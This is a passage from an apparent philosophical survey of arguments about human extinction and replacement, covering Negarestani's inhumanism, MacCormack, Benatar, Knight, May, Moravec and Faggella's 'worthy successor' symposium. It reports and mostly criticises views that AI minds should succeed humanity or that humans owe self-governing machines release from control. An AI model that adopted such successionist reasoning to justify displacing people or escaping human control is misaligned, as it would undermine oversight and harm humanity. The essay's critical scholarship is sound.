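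Woodward (2012) argues in *The End of Time* that Lyotard told the man's story as a fable that a society devoted to technology and economic growth would tell to justify itself, though many readers have taken it for Lyotard's own view. The fable's hero is complexity, the pockets of order that persist despite the universe's drift towards disorder, and humans matter in it only because their brains are the most complex things known. Lyotard rejected this as a guide to action. He feared that people who judged everything by its efficiency could dismiss the whole Third World as a poorly performing system.

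Woodward also reports a scientific objection that the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson made against transhumanists who tell much the same story in earnest. Evolution does not generally favour complexity, since simple organisms often survive better than complicated ones. People who see matter as progressing towards mind are projecting a human wish for purpose onto nature. If he is right, nobody can defend replacing humans by saying that the universe was heading towards more complex minds.

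### Brassier's nihilism

Brassier drew a different lesson from the sun's death. He relied on an argument by the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux against what Meillassoux called correlationism, the view that we can never think about the world apart from our relation to it. Meillassoux pointed out that scientists use radioactive decay to date events from before life on Earth. He argued that correlationists cannot make proper sense of these dates, because they concern a world that nobody was thinking about. Brassier argued similarly about the future, saying that if the world will carry on after the last thought, its existence does not depend on what it means to anyone.

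Brassier (2007), in *Nihil unbound*, calls this conclusion nihilism and thinks philosophers should pursue it as far as it goes and stop protecting the experience of meaning from science. Woodward quotes his view that reality is "indifferent to our existence" and his demand that philosophy be more than "a sop to the pathetic twinge of human self-esteem". Brassier celebrates the loss of an illusion. He predicts extinction and refuses to console anyone, but that is different from wanting it.

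He is right that the universe is indifferent to us. But that indifference can't make what matters to us matter any less. A nurse who sits up with a frightened patient does some good that night, whatever happens to the sun in five billion years. The universe's indifference is a loss only for people who thought value needed its support. It also counts against those who want machines to succeed us for the universe's sake, because the universe won't care about our replacements either.

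Brassier's position also has trouble accounting for reasons. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished the "manifest image", in which people are persons who hold beliefs and act for reasons, from the "scientific image", in which they are complex physical systems. Sellars thought we needed both, but on Woodward's reading, Brassier wanted the scientific image to destroy the manifest one. If nobody holds beliefs for reasons, however, nobody has a reason to believe in nihilism. Brassier later said that the book's final chapters had confused claims about concepts with claims about what exists.

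Negarestani instead built his philosophy on reasons. Kersten (2023) traces his path from criticisms of Land and of Brassier's nihilism to the Pittsburgh School, a group of Sellars-influenced philosophers who study how people hold one another to norms.

### From humanism to inhumanism

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) begins by arguing that human beings are distinguished by their ability to enter what Sellars called the space of reasons. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, but nobody asks it to justify its response. A woman who shouts "Fire!" has made a claim, so other people may ask how she knows and hold her responsible if she was wrong. Negarestani calls the ability to respond to one's surroundings sentience and the ability to give and ask for reasons sapience. Many animals are sentient, but being human, in the sense he cares about, means being sapient.

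He turns next to commitments. Anyone who says that a ball is blue is committed to its being coloured and not red, whether or not she has thought about it. Other consequences are less obvious. Suppose a village debating society has a rule that anyone who can argue a case may join. Its founders, all middle-aged men, pictured members like themselves. Then a fourteen-year-old girl applies and argues well. Nobody meant to admit children, but the rule commits the society to admitting her. The members can let her in, rewrite the rule or explain why age matters, but they cannot keep the rule and turn her away without giving a reason. If they let her in, they may have to move their meetings out of the pub. They will also find that "member" no longer means what they thought it did, although none of them set out to change its meaning.

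Negarestani believes humanists are in the same position. They are committed to humanity, which is significant because it can reason. To be sincere in that commitment, they have to work out what else it commits them to and change their practices and beliefs to fit. They can never finish doing this, because in ordinary reasoning, unlike in a mathematical proof, a new fact can force people to withdraw a conclusion that was sensible before. So nobody can tell in advance where the commitment will lead.

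Humanists also cannot protect a favourite picture of the human from this process. Negarestani (2014) argues in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* that only reasoning can assess or correct reasoning, which he calls the autonomy of reason. If someone says that people must stay as they are because nature or tradition made them so, others can ask why that should settle what they ought to become. Facts about what humans are still constrain what people can do, and an engineer who ignores them will fail, but they do not amount to a reason for humans to remain that way.

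He concludes that people who commit themselves to the human "effectively start erasing its canonical portrait". He borrows Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand and washed away by a wave, but in his version the wave is human reasoning. Each new portrait has fewer fixed features than the last, until people may wonder whether "human" is still a useful name for what remains. He calls this revision inhumanism, and he insists that people can reach it only through Enlightenment humanism.

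This sets him against antihumanists as well as traditional humanists. In *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, Negarestani calls the two camps "two faces of the same coin". Traditional humanists say that people have a fixed essence and revere it, while antihumanists try to diminish that essence. Both ask what humans are by nature, then draw conclusions about what people ought to do. In doing so, they rely on the practice of giving reasons, which they leave out of their account of the human.

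The argument is partly persuasive, because people who reason have to be ready to change their minds, including about themselves. But Negarestani also makes the stronger claim that a commitment to humanity makes no sense without "perpetual revision and construction". The debating society could review its rule every year and find good reasons to keep it each time, and its members would have reasoned as well as if they had changed it. So a commitment to reason can lead people beyond their present idea of the human, but whether it should do so in a given case depends on the reasons available.

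### Could a machine be human?

Negarestani's December 2025 essay for Triple Ampersand restates the position and applies it to AI. He writes that the human is "not biologically owned" but is "a normative entitlement, a transferable right", meaning a standing that people hold because they can make judgments and answer for them. Anything else that became able to do this could acquire the same standing, whatever it was made of. The shorter summary, which he prefaced by warning that he had since found faults in it, mentions both animals and machines as candidates.

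Acquiring this standing would create duties on both sides. Anyone who judges a new agent to be rational owes it recognition and must not dominate or enslave it. If it can bind itself by norms, people may no longer use it as a tool. In the summary he puts this as a command, "Liberate that which liberates itself from you". The new agent would have to justify its claims and accept correction, since that is how it qualified. It would also owe people the same recognition, because they would hold the same standing.

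For Negarestani, power alone would not make a machine a rational agent. He says that calling a system superintelligent when it cannot answer for what it does is "coronation without jurisdiction". He does not seem to think that present AI models meet his test, since he describes a model as projecting futures "it cannot want". According to *A Darkness unto Itself*, a later essay on the Triple Ampersand site, the criterion of rational agency in his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) still holds, but AI is developing in a way the book did not describe. Systems are acting more and more effectively without acquiring the kind of rationality he had in mind. Machines might therefore become able to displace people without becoming rational agents that people would be obliged to make room for.

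### Does this license replacement?

Negarestani calls the right to human standing "transferable" in the sense that others may acquire it, and he never says that its present holders would forfeit it. A woman who teaches her daughter Welsh can still speak it herself. Similarly, people can decide that biology is inessential to being human without making any living human dispensable. Living people already give and ask for reasons, so anyone who killed or subjugated them would violate the duties that come with that standing.

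Negarestani himself denies in the 2025 essay that his inhumanism celebrates the nonhuman or the posthuman, and adds that it is "certainly not a license for antihuman liquidation". In a 2018 conversation about *Intelligence and Spirit* with Robin Mackay, the book's editor, he made fun of posthumanists who dream of "sentient lava lamps", and complained that they and conservative humanists both start from a fixed idea of the human. When Mackay asked how to contribute to the emancipation of intelligence, Negarestani said through education, starting with the nurturing of small children.

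But Negarestani gives no reason to keep *Homo sapiens* in existence. In the same conversation he compares future intelligences to children. He says we recognise and commemorate our parents but do not let them impede what we can become, and that the same should hold for the minds that follow us. Children have no right to push their parents aside, but they normally outlive them, and nobody calls that an injustice. Suppose people freely chose to have fewer children in each generation while machines that met his criterion grew in number. When the last person died, the species would end but the human, as he defines it, would survive, and his argument gives no grounds for regarding this as a loss.

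He therefore rules out a violent replacement but has no evident objection to a voluntary one. He also considers it a duty to give up control over artificial agents once they can govern themselves. If such agents came to outnumber people or outdo them at most things, humans would become obsolete, but in a milder way than Land expects, because the machines would still have to answer to the people they had overtaken.

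### Bodies and feelings

Critics can object that Negarestani has reduced people to their capacity for argument. Mackay put a version of this objection to him in 2018, asking what had happened to the unconscious and whether a mind could be intelligent without sexuality, dreams or irrational drives. He pointed out that human intelligence grew out of blind strivings. Negarestani replied that people who demand emotions from a machine cannot say what emotions are, and told them to "Grow up!" He accepts that feelings have helped people make discoveries, but he holds that having a feeling does not establish its accuracy and that people have to reason about it. He also thinks a mature science might devise emotions that evolution never gave us. In response to the point about origins, he says that natural processes condition our thinking without controlling it.

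This is a good answer to the claim that feelings are a separate source of knowledge. But feelings also matter because of what it is like to have them. The pain of a toothache is itself a reason to want it to stop. Hurting a dog is wrong even though the dog cannot ask for a justification. Negarestani can agree that rational agents have duties to dogs, but he would then have to admit that some of what makes a life matter lies in sentience, which his definition of the human leaves out. A machine could be excellent at giving reasons and feel nothing, and it is far from clear that a world containing only such machines would continue what was valuable in ours.

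Lyotard contrasts more sharply with Negarestani. He also used the word "inhuman", but for two things that he wanted to keep apart. One is the system of development that sacrifices people to efficiency, and the other is a remnant of infancy in each person that education never fully controls. A baby cannot speak, stand up or calculate its advantage, yet Lyotard calls the child "eminently the human", because he sees its helplessness as a sign of so many possibilities. He thinks adults owe a debt to this early state, and that art and philosophy come from it. Negarestani defines a human being as someone who can already take part in an argument, so on his definition infants are only potentially human.

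Neither Lyotard's dialogue nor the toothache example gives people a reason to favour their own species as such. The woman in the dialogue asks for a body that can suffer, and engineers might one day build one. The objection adds the condition that successors be able to suffer, which is much harder to check than whether they can argue.

### Who decides who can reason?

Powerful people have also used reason as a test for others. An essay in the journal Glass Bead supports Negarestani's project but takes this history seriously. It quotes Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer, on scientists who had reluctantly conceded that Black people were human. Fanon wrote that they agreed in the abstract, but that on certain points the white man "remained intractable", and that reason was absent whenever Fanon himself was present. The essay also discusses Frank Wilderson, who holds that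 humanist thought has depended on excluding Black people, so they cannot simply be added later to a humanity that will eventually include everyone.

The Glass Bead essay answers that racists and sexists have invoked reason illegitimately. Science does not support a hierarchy of races, and people discovered this by reasoning. The essay cites the *Xenofeminist Manifesto*, which says that to call rationality patriarchal by nature "is to concede defeat", because it surrenders science to the men who have dominated it. The essay concludes that the people excluded from intellectual and political life are now the best placed to reinvent reason.

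That is a fair defence of reasoning, but it doesn't settle who should judge whether a candidate can reason. Fanon's scientists had the right principle and still failed to apply it to the man in front of them. If human standing depends on passing into "the domain of judgments", people who profit from machine labour would have a motive to decide that no machine ever passes. Powerful machines might in turn conclude that human arguments were too slow and muddled to count. The philosopher David Roden has also stressed the possibility of successors so alien that neither side could recognise the other's reasoning.

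In 2014 Negarestani mocked the question "who decides?" as an automatic response of lazy Marxists. By 2025 he was calling for institutions in which people can challenge claims to authority and correct mistakes, and he noted that reasoners can deceive in sophisticated ways. This is an improvement, but such institutions do little for anyone not yet admitted to them. A simpler safeguard would be to guarantee every living human standing without a test and apply his criterion only to newcomers. He could adopt this rule, but he would have to justify it by something other than the ability to reason.

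### Humanism under another name?

Some readers may suspect that inhumanism is only humanism under a new name. Negarestani largely agrees, describing it in the summary as "an amplification of rational humanism". Kant already held in the eighteenth century that morality concerns all rational beings, not just humans. Negarestani adds that rational beings can keep changing what they are, and that people who value reason should want them to.

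A humanism that leads beyond the human seems paradoxical partly because "human" is used in two ways. If it means *Homo sapiens*, a commitment to reason does lead beyond the human, because machines or members of other species might reason too. If it means any being that answers to reasons, reasoning cannot take anyone beyond the human, and inhumanists are simply consistent humanists. Negarestani moves from the first meaning to the second when he says that reason is what makes humanity significant.

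A humanist can object to that step. Humanists have valued human beings as well as human capacities, and someone can be committed to people without being committed to a definition of them. A woman devoted to her brother may admire his intelligence, but she would not accept an equally clever or cleverer man in his place, even if she granted that the stranger has every right her brother has. If people care about humanity in something like this way, they can welcome other rational agents as equals and still regard the disappearance of human beings as a loss. Negarestani has shown that such people owe respect to any machine that can reason with them, but not that the machine's existence would make up for human extinction.

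## Would the Earth be better with no humans and no successors?

Land and Negarestani both expect intelligence of some kind to continue after humans have been displaced. Other writers want no successors. Patricia MacCormack, an Australian philosopher working in Britain, wants humans to die out so that the rest of life can flourish. David Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm, and a line of German pessimists thought existence itself was a misfortune. MacCormack, Benatar and the pessimists all think the world would be better without people, but they picture very different worlds afterwards, and a reader can accept one of their arguments while rejecting the others.

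### MacCormack's case against human privilege

In *The Ahuman Manifesto*, MacCormack (2020) argues that people treat other living things as if they existed for human use, and that this does immense harm in farms, slaughterhouses, laboratories and forests. She says all humans share in this privilege, including those whom other humans oppress. She takes two examples from the feminist writer Carol J. Adams of people who cared about one excluded group but ate another. Adams was astonished to find a supporter of a pet rescue shelter serving ham sandwiches and a feminist conference serving meat, dairy and eggs.

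MacCormack thinks ordinary reform cannot solve this problem. Campaigners for women or racial minorities usually demand that society recognise these groups as fully human. She compares society to a pyramid with very little room at the top, and says that such campaigns change who stands there but leave the pyramid in place. Other animals cannot campaign, so they always come last. She therefore proposes that people stop wanting to count as human. She admits that this proposal is contentious when many people are still waiting to be counted as human, and that fighting for others is a luxury for the privileged, herself included.

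She is right that people can win rights for themselves and still mistreat animals, but that doesn't mean reform has to exclude animals. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found the society that became the RSPCA. People could also give up their privilege without giving up having children. If they ate no animals and left wild places alone, they would do far less of the harm she describes, so she needs the further premise that humans will never live like that. That premise is a prediction about how people will behave, and her argument about privilege doesn't establish it.

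### What she asks people to do

In a 2021 essay for Screening the Past, MacCormack listed the manifesto's five demands. People should give up human privilege, become vegans who oppose all use of animals, stop reproducing, find ways of expressing themselves that do not put humans at the centre, and care for the world until they are gone. She defines "ahuman" as being a human organism while rejecting the idea that humans are exceptional. A passage from the book, reproduced on the hostile blog Stand Firm in Faith, shows that she uses "death" to mean both the slow end of humanity through childlessness and the end of the habit of seeing everything in human terms.

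MacCormack says she does not call for mass death, genocide or eugenics. In Anglia Ruskin University's *Book advocates embracing human extinction*, she explained that people would stop having children and would look after everyone already here, human or not, so "no life is lost, no being is mourned". Novák (2021), in *If the world is dystopic, why fear an apocalypse?*, notes that she does want people to think differently about suicide and euthanasia. But he distinguishes her from pro-mortalists, who hold that people would often do well to kill themselves and that killing others without their consent is often permissible. MacCormack also defends eating the human dead, provided nobody used violence to cause the death.

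Some of MacCormack's sentences are hard to reconcile with this programme. The New York Review of Books quotes her as "deeply saddened" that neither plague nor war has ever annihilated the species, which sounds like regret that mass death did not go further. She also writes that "all humans should be neutered", and calls this the opposite of eugenics because nobody would choose who may reproduce. Sterilising everyone would avoid favouring one group, but doing it to unwilling people would still wrong them gravely. Novák worries that she does too little in the book to distance her argument from ecofascism, an ideology that blames environmental damage on overpopulation, mainly in Asia and Africa. When MacCormack claims that all reproduction produces "the same", she ignores that those who suffer most from climate change have often done least to cause it.

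MacCormack criticises scholars who speak on behalf of other species, and says that all knowledge is human knowledge and serves human interests. Alexander, in *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, complains that she nevertheless judges humanity from a fixed and "all too human moral standpoint". A moral view can be correct even though humans hold it. But if all knowledge served human interests, MacCormack could not know that animals would be better off without us. She would do better to drop her claim about knowledge. People can see that a pig in a slaughterhouse is suffering even though they don't share its language, and once they see this they can also learn to treat pigs better.

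### The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement

Les Knight, a retired substitute teacher in Oregon, reached a similar conclusion. The New York Times' *Earth now has 8 billion humans. This man wishes there were none* (2022) describes how he grew up watching timber companies cut down the state's forests and had a vasectomy in 1973, at 25. He later founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters believe that nature will recover if people stop having children. His beliefs come from deep ecology, which holds that other species matter as much as humans.

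Knight insists that extinction be voluntary. In the first issue of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's *These EXIT Times* (1991), he says the "may" in its motto, "May we live long and die out", expresses a wish and not a command. He calls killing people immoral and disowns anyone who would bring about extinction by force. When asked why supporters don't kill themselves, he says they can do more good by living. The movement has no membership list, and even a couple with six children can join by deciding to have no more.

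MacCormack and Knight both want humans to die out by not having children, and both want those already alive to be cared for. Knight demands much less, since he asks for a single decision and MacCormack wants people to change how they eat, speak and think of themselves. They also disagree about Knight's request that supporters put nature's concerns above those of humans, because MacCormack wants to abolish such rankings.

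Knight concedes that the chances of everyone volunteering are "slim and none", but he counts every decision not to have a child as a success. If he is right, much of the benefit comes from having fewer people, and someone could accept his reasoning but stop at a smaller population. A supporter of extinction can reply that a small population might grow again, but a plan for universal childlessness is at least as fragile, because it fails if even a few communities keep having children.

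Critics of the movement also say that population size is the wrong target. John Wilmoth, director of the United Nations' population division, told The New York Times that consumption was the problem out of control. India has a huge population but emits little greenhouse gas per person, while the United States has far fewer people and emits much more. Stephanie Feldstein of the Center for Biological Diversity counters that population growth still puts pressure on other species. She says wildlife populations fell by 70 per cent during the half-century in which the human population doubled. Environmental damage depends on both how many people there are and how they live, so people could reduce it by changing either, without going extinct.

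### Does the harm outweigh what humans add?

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) gives a more cautious version of the environmental argument. He argues that humans devastate the lives of conscious animals by changing the climate, spreading into other species' habitats and raising vast numbers of animals in factory farms. If that were all, he writes, the end of humanity would simply be a good thing. But humans also reason, make art and do science, and these would disappear with them. He concludes tentatively that extinction would be a tragedy but might still make the world better. He compares humanity to King Lear, who does serious wrong and brings about his own ruin but keeps our sympathy.

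Some people would object that nobody would be left to miss Shakespeare. May replies that people value art and science because they find them good, so the world would lose something if art and science ceased to exist. MacCormack dismisses this kind of thinking. When the narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) laments that nature will have nobody to admire it, MacCormack writes that she was delighted by the approaching end of such arrogant people. But May claims only that human appreciation of forests has some value, which is much more modest than claiming that forests exist for human benefit.

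To compare this value with the harm, May asks how many people we would sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works. He answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He also expects that rescuers who had to choose between the art in the Louvre and several people inside would save the people. He argues that if art is worth so little compared with human lives, it cannot justify the torment of so many animals unless animals matter far less than we do.

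These examples prove less than May needs. Most people would refuse to kill one person to save five others, but they do not think one life is worth more than five. They think killing is wrong, so their refusal to kill for Shakespeare does not reveal how valuable his plays are. The Louvre example avoids this problem, but what it shows is that people value human lives very highly. If those lives are mostly good, their goodness belongs on the human side of the comparison along with the art. May's essay leaves out ordinary happiness, though he includes it in his later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*

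His comparison also requires an estimate of how other animals would fare without us. Factory farming would end, which would be an enormous gain if most farmed animals have lives of misery. The effect on wild animals is much harder to judge. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, and in a stable population only about two of a pair's offspring live long enough to replace their parents. Nobody knows how much young fish feel, but many birds and mammals also die young, from hunger, disease or predators. If their short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a planet with more wilderness might contain more suffering too. May grants that nature is not peaceful, but says that no other species preys on animals as widely as we do. That is a good reason to condemn human conduct, but total suffering could still rise without us.

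MacCormack can answer that she never proposed to add up pleasures and pains. She wants other creatures to live on their own terms, and a hunted deer does that in a way a caged hen cannot. This position is coherent, but it weakens her appeal to suffering, because she would have to prefer a wild world even if animals suffered more in it. Alexander, who follows Nietzsche in regarding cruelty as indispensable to life, says she never addresses the point in the manifesto.

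People might also be worth keeping for the good they could still do. The blogger at Delight Springs (2026) asks whether we owe it to the future of life to stay and clean up our mess. *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018), a reply to May, asks why people should not just stop destroying the world. May sees no sign that they will. But voluntary extinction would require nearly everyone to give up having children, something they care about deeply, for the sake of other species. People capable of that could surely give up factory farming, a much smaller sacrifice. So May's pessimism about reform counts even more strongly against voluntary extinction.

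### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar's main argument has nothing to do with the environment. He first presented it in 1997, in *Why it is better never to come into existence*, and developed it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar makes four claims:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody exists to benefit.
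4. When pleasure is absent, that is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Suppose that a couple are deciding whether to have a daughter, Nora. If they do, her life will contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Nora exists | Nora never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 10 units: bad | None: good |
| Pleasure | 90 units: good | None: not bad |

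Suppose Nora's life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Most people would subtract the pain from the pleasure and conclude that her life would be worth having. Benatar instead considers pain and pleasure separately. Never existing is better with respect to pain, because it avoids the 10 units. Existing has no advantage with respect to pleasure, because without Nora there would be nobody to miss the 90 units. So never existing is better in one respect and worse in none. The same holds for anyone whose life would contain any pain, and Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

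He supports the last two claims by appealing to how people ordinarily think. People who could have had a happy child but didn't may regret it for their own sake, but not for the child's. We feel sad for suffering people in a distant country, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. And while a child's likely misery seems a reason not to have her, it would be odd to have a child for the child's sake.

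### Does the asymmetry survive?

Benatar treats the two absences differently, and it is hard to find a single standard that justifies this. If we ask what is good or bad for Nora, neither absence seems to be either, because she does not exist in the right-hand column. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out a version of this objection, that non-existence is not a state anyone can be in and so cannot be better for anybody. If we ask how good the world is, both absences count. The world without Nora avoids 10 units of pain but misses 90 units of pleasure, so it is worse by 80.

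Benatar answers that the absence of pain can be good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. According to the blog For the Love of Wisdom, he has also said that the asymmetry concerns what is good or bad for the person who would have existed, not how good the world is. He could mean that we should consider the interests Nora would have had. But she would also have had an interest in pleasure, so he needs a reason to count her interest in avoiding pain and ignore the rest.

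The ordinary judgments he cites do not supply one. We may not grieve for the happy people missing from an empty island, but few of us feel much relief that no miserable people live there. Perhaps parents have no duty to create happy children simply because such a duty would take over their lives. The same judgments also fit a weaker asymmetry, on which it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable overall, but nobody has a duty to create someone whose life will be good. That view would leave Nora's parents free to have her. Benatar needs the stronger claim that the pleasures in a good life can never compensate for its pains when we decide whether to start it.

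The stronger claim has very implausible consequences. DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, objects that it implies any amount of harm would make a life not worth starting. Even if Nora could have a century of joy marred by a single pinprick, it would be better for her never to exist. Benatar accepts this. He also holds, in a passage quoted by Brown, that a life with no bad in it at all would be "neither a harm nor a benefit", and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. But one flawless life could be twice as happy as another. If each is exactly as good as never existing, the two should be equally good, and plainly they are not. It is more reasonable to doubt claim 4 than to deny that happiness benefits the person who has it.

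Benatar can still argue that actual lives contain far more suffering than a pinprick. He thinks most people overestimate how well their lives go because they forget or ignore constant minor discomforts, such as being too hot or too cold, as well as much worse things. Magnusson (2019) concludes that this claim about the quality of life supports antinatalism, and that the asymmetry argument is unsuccessful and unnecessary.

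The quality-of-life argument is the more serious one, since some people suffer terribly and no parent can rule that out for their child. But evidence that people somewhat overrate their lives would not show that their lives are bad. Benatar would have to show that nearly everyone is wrong by a wide margin. The critic in The New York Review of Books replies that his room is a little chilly, but he can put on a sweater. That is a fair response to the trivial complaints, though it would not answer someone in constant agony.

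Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, says that Benatar's doctrine is insulting because it implies that, on our own terms, it would have been better if each of us had never existed. Benatar does not infer that people should kill themselves. He distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, since someone who already exists usually has an interest in going on. DeGrazia questions how much this distinction can support. The distinction also does not limit the asymmetry to humans, so Benatar's argument, if it worked, would apply to every creature that can feel pain, including deer and any sentient machines. His ideal world would therefore contain none of the animal life that MacCormack hopes to save.

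### The German pessimists

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that all living things are expressions of a blind will that can never be satisfied. In his view, people suffer while they want something and become bored soon after they get it. He suggested that anyone who believes pleasure outweighs pain in the world should compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten. He recommended that people free themselves from the will through compassion and self-denial.

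His successor Eduard von Hartmann, whose *Philosophy of the Unconscious* appeared in 1869, thought individual self-denial was futile. Even if all humans died out through abstinence, he argued, the force behind the world would carry on and might produce a similar species. He hoped that progress would gradually cure people of the illusion that happiness is possible, until humanity could end the will, and the universe with it. Few people will accept his metaphysics, but he saw a real problem for anyone who wants to end suffering by ending humanity. Other animals would still suffer, and another intelligent species might evolve.

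The German writer Ulrich Horstmann drew a more violent conclusion in *Das Untier* ("The Beast"), published in 1983 while the peace movement was protesting against nuclear missiles. He described history as a slaughterhouse and proposed that humanity use its nuclear weapons to destroy itself and all other life, returning the world to the peace of inorganic matter. Some critics suspected satire, though his later work expressed the same distaste for the world. His plan would inflict enormous suffering on billions of people and animals that had no say in it, so pity for the animal being eaten in Schopenhauer's example cannot justify it.

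### Condemning humanity without wishing it gone

Ian James Kidd argues that people can judge humanity very harshly without hating it or wanting it to end. In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, his Daily Philosophy review of May's *Should We Go Extinct?*, he defines misanthropy as a critical moral judgement of humanity as a whole. Such a misanthrope thinks that cruelty, greed, arrogance and wilful ignorance run through our institutions and habits, but she may feel more sadness than contempt and be fond of most of the people she knows.

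Kidd describes several ways of living with this verdict. He takes two of his labels from Kant: the Enemy of Mankind, who wants to attack humanity, and the Fugitive from Mankind, who withdraws from it. Activists try to bring about lasting moral improvement, while Quietists try to live decently without becoming too entangled in a corrupt world. Kidd treats the call for extinction as a very radical form of activism that aims at our disappearance instead of our improvement. He finds activism, quietism and the thought of extinction in May's book. He says that a misanthrope torn between such stances is in a painful predicament, because each is a way of life and nobody can follow them all.

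He also draws on the philosopher David E. Cooper, who says that we can condemn cruelty to animals simply because people inflict needless suffering, without weighing human happiness against animal happiness. Condemning humanity is therefore much easier than showing that the world would be better without it, which requires comparing everything good and bad that humans do with whatever would happen in their absence. Cooper himself rejects plans for extinction as nihilistic and unrealistic.

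Kidd describes May's final answer as ambivalent. May writes that if we cannot find a more morally sensitive way to live, the world might be better off without us. Kidd says that a pessimistic misanthrope will think our failings too entrenched for us to find such a way, but he treats our capacity to improve as an open question. Even such a pessimist has to consider the uncertainty about wild animals, so she can be sure that humanity deserves condemnation but unsure whether its absence would help.

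### A chosen end and an imposed one

Whether the world would be better without humans is a separate question from what anyone may do about it. Surgeons may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs, even if the outcome would be better. Similarly, someone who killed or forcibly sterilised people to bring about extinction would wrong each of them, even if forests recovered as a result. May partly recognises this when he distinguishes existing people, who have much to lose by dying, from possible people, who would lose nothing by never being born.

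If everyone freely consented to a childless end, nobody would suffer that wrong, but the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to care for them. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what they did would also lose its point. A voluntary end could therefore be permissible and still be a great misfortune. Even a conclusive argument that the Earth would be better without us would not make it permissible to impose a childless end on anyone.

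The difference matters because a voluntary extinction has to be almost unanimous. If one person in a thousand declined, there would still be eight million people, more than enough to repopulate the planet. Anyone determined to see humanity end would have to compel the rest or give up. Knight has chosen not to compel anyone, and he told The New York Times that he never expected to succeed.

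## Would better minds be entitled to take our place?

Unlike Benatar and the German pessimists, who wanted fewer minds in the universe or none at all, successionists want more. They think existence can be very good, and that artificial minds could have far more of what makes it good than people ever will. If they are right, we have some reason to build such minds, but successionists still need a further argument to show that humans should make way for them.

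### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would become as complex as people within a century and eventually surpass anything we know. He expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec called robots our progeny because they would inherit our culture. In the passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he says that people pass on culture as well as genes. They store it in their brains, in libraries and increasingly in computers, and it has evolved faster and faster since the invention of printing. Culture still depends on humans to sustain it, but he says "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, because they will then be able to pass culture on to other machines.

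This gives Moravec a real basis for comparing robots to children, but only a culture survives in his story. Greek tragedy outlived the Athenians who wrote it, and its survival did not make their deaths any less bad. Moravec also says that people should use the foresight evolution has given them to steer evolution towards minds with still more foresight. Foresight is useful to anyone with goals, but its usefulness alone gives us no reason to let someone else's goals replace ours.

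Moravec also offered living people a way to join the machines. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review of the book for The New Yorker, describes an operation in which a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. For each layer, the robot writes a program that does the same job as the tissue. The patient presses a button to switch between the two, and the surgeon removes the tissue only when the patient is satisfied that she can't tell the difference. By the end, her skull is empty and her mind is running on a machine.

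If this worked, the patient would become one of humanity's successors instead of being replaced by them. Leithauser suggests that a person who could not die might no longer be human, so that on the day "man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". But this kind of extinction would kill nobody, which makes it much easier to accept than the usual kind. Moravec also wanted to include other animals, such as dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid. His future therefore looks more like one in which humans and other animals join their successors than one in which they are displaced, although he also wrote of humanity being swept away.

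Moravec paid less attention to whether the machines would feel anything. He used "pain" for a message that makes a robot stop what it is doing, and "pleasure" for one that makes it carry on. Leithauser complains that Moravec soon dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots had the same feelings as people. A robot could respond to both kinds of message without feeling anything, and then its life would not be good or bad for it. Anyone who wants to replace humans with better minds therefore has to require more of those minds than responding to such messages.

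### What makes a successor worthy?

Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who does market research on AI, does require more. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from now on. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints this definition from Wired's report on a symposium about the idea. Faggella told Wired's reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not AI that remains humanity's tool for ever.

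He organised another symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He said AI might spread the flame much further than humans could, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we could never imagine. So a worthy successor would have to be conscious as well as powerful and wise, and do more for conscious life than we can. By this standard, a machine that killed everyone to make paperclips would be unworthy.

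Faggella's definition also depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and people differ. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the New York event, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him that most people in the room disagreed. Carson might still prefer human control however wise the machine was. Someone else might prefer the machine's rule only because it had talked her into it, and her preference would then be better evidence of its persuasiveness than of its worth. Faggella could avoid both problems by defining worth by what the successor does for consciousness instead of by what people prefer, but he would then have to explain why people who disagree should accept the successor's rule.

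The other guests disagreed about what should happen to people. Some were transhumanists who hoped an improved version of humanity would survive. A biologist wanted AI to find the best way to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from one of the major AI companies didn't mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because developers had trained AIs on human writing. This is a weaker version of Moravec's argument about culture. A widow may treasure her husband's letters, but they don't keep him alive, and AIs trained on human writing wouldn't keep humanity alive either.

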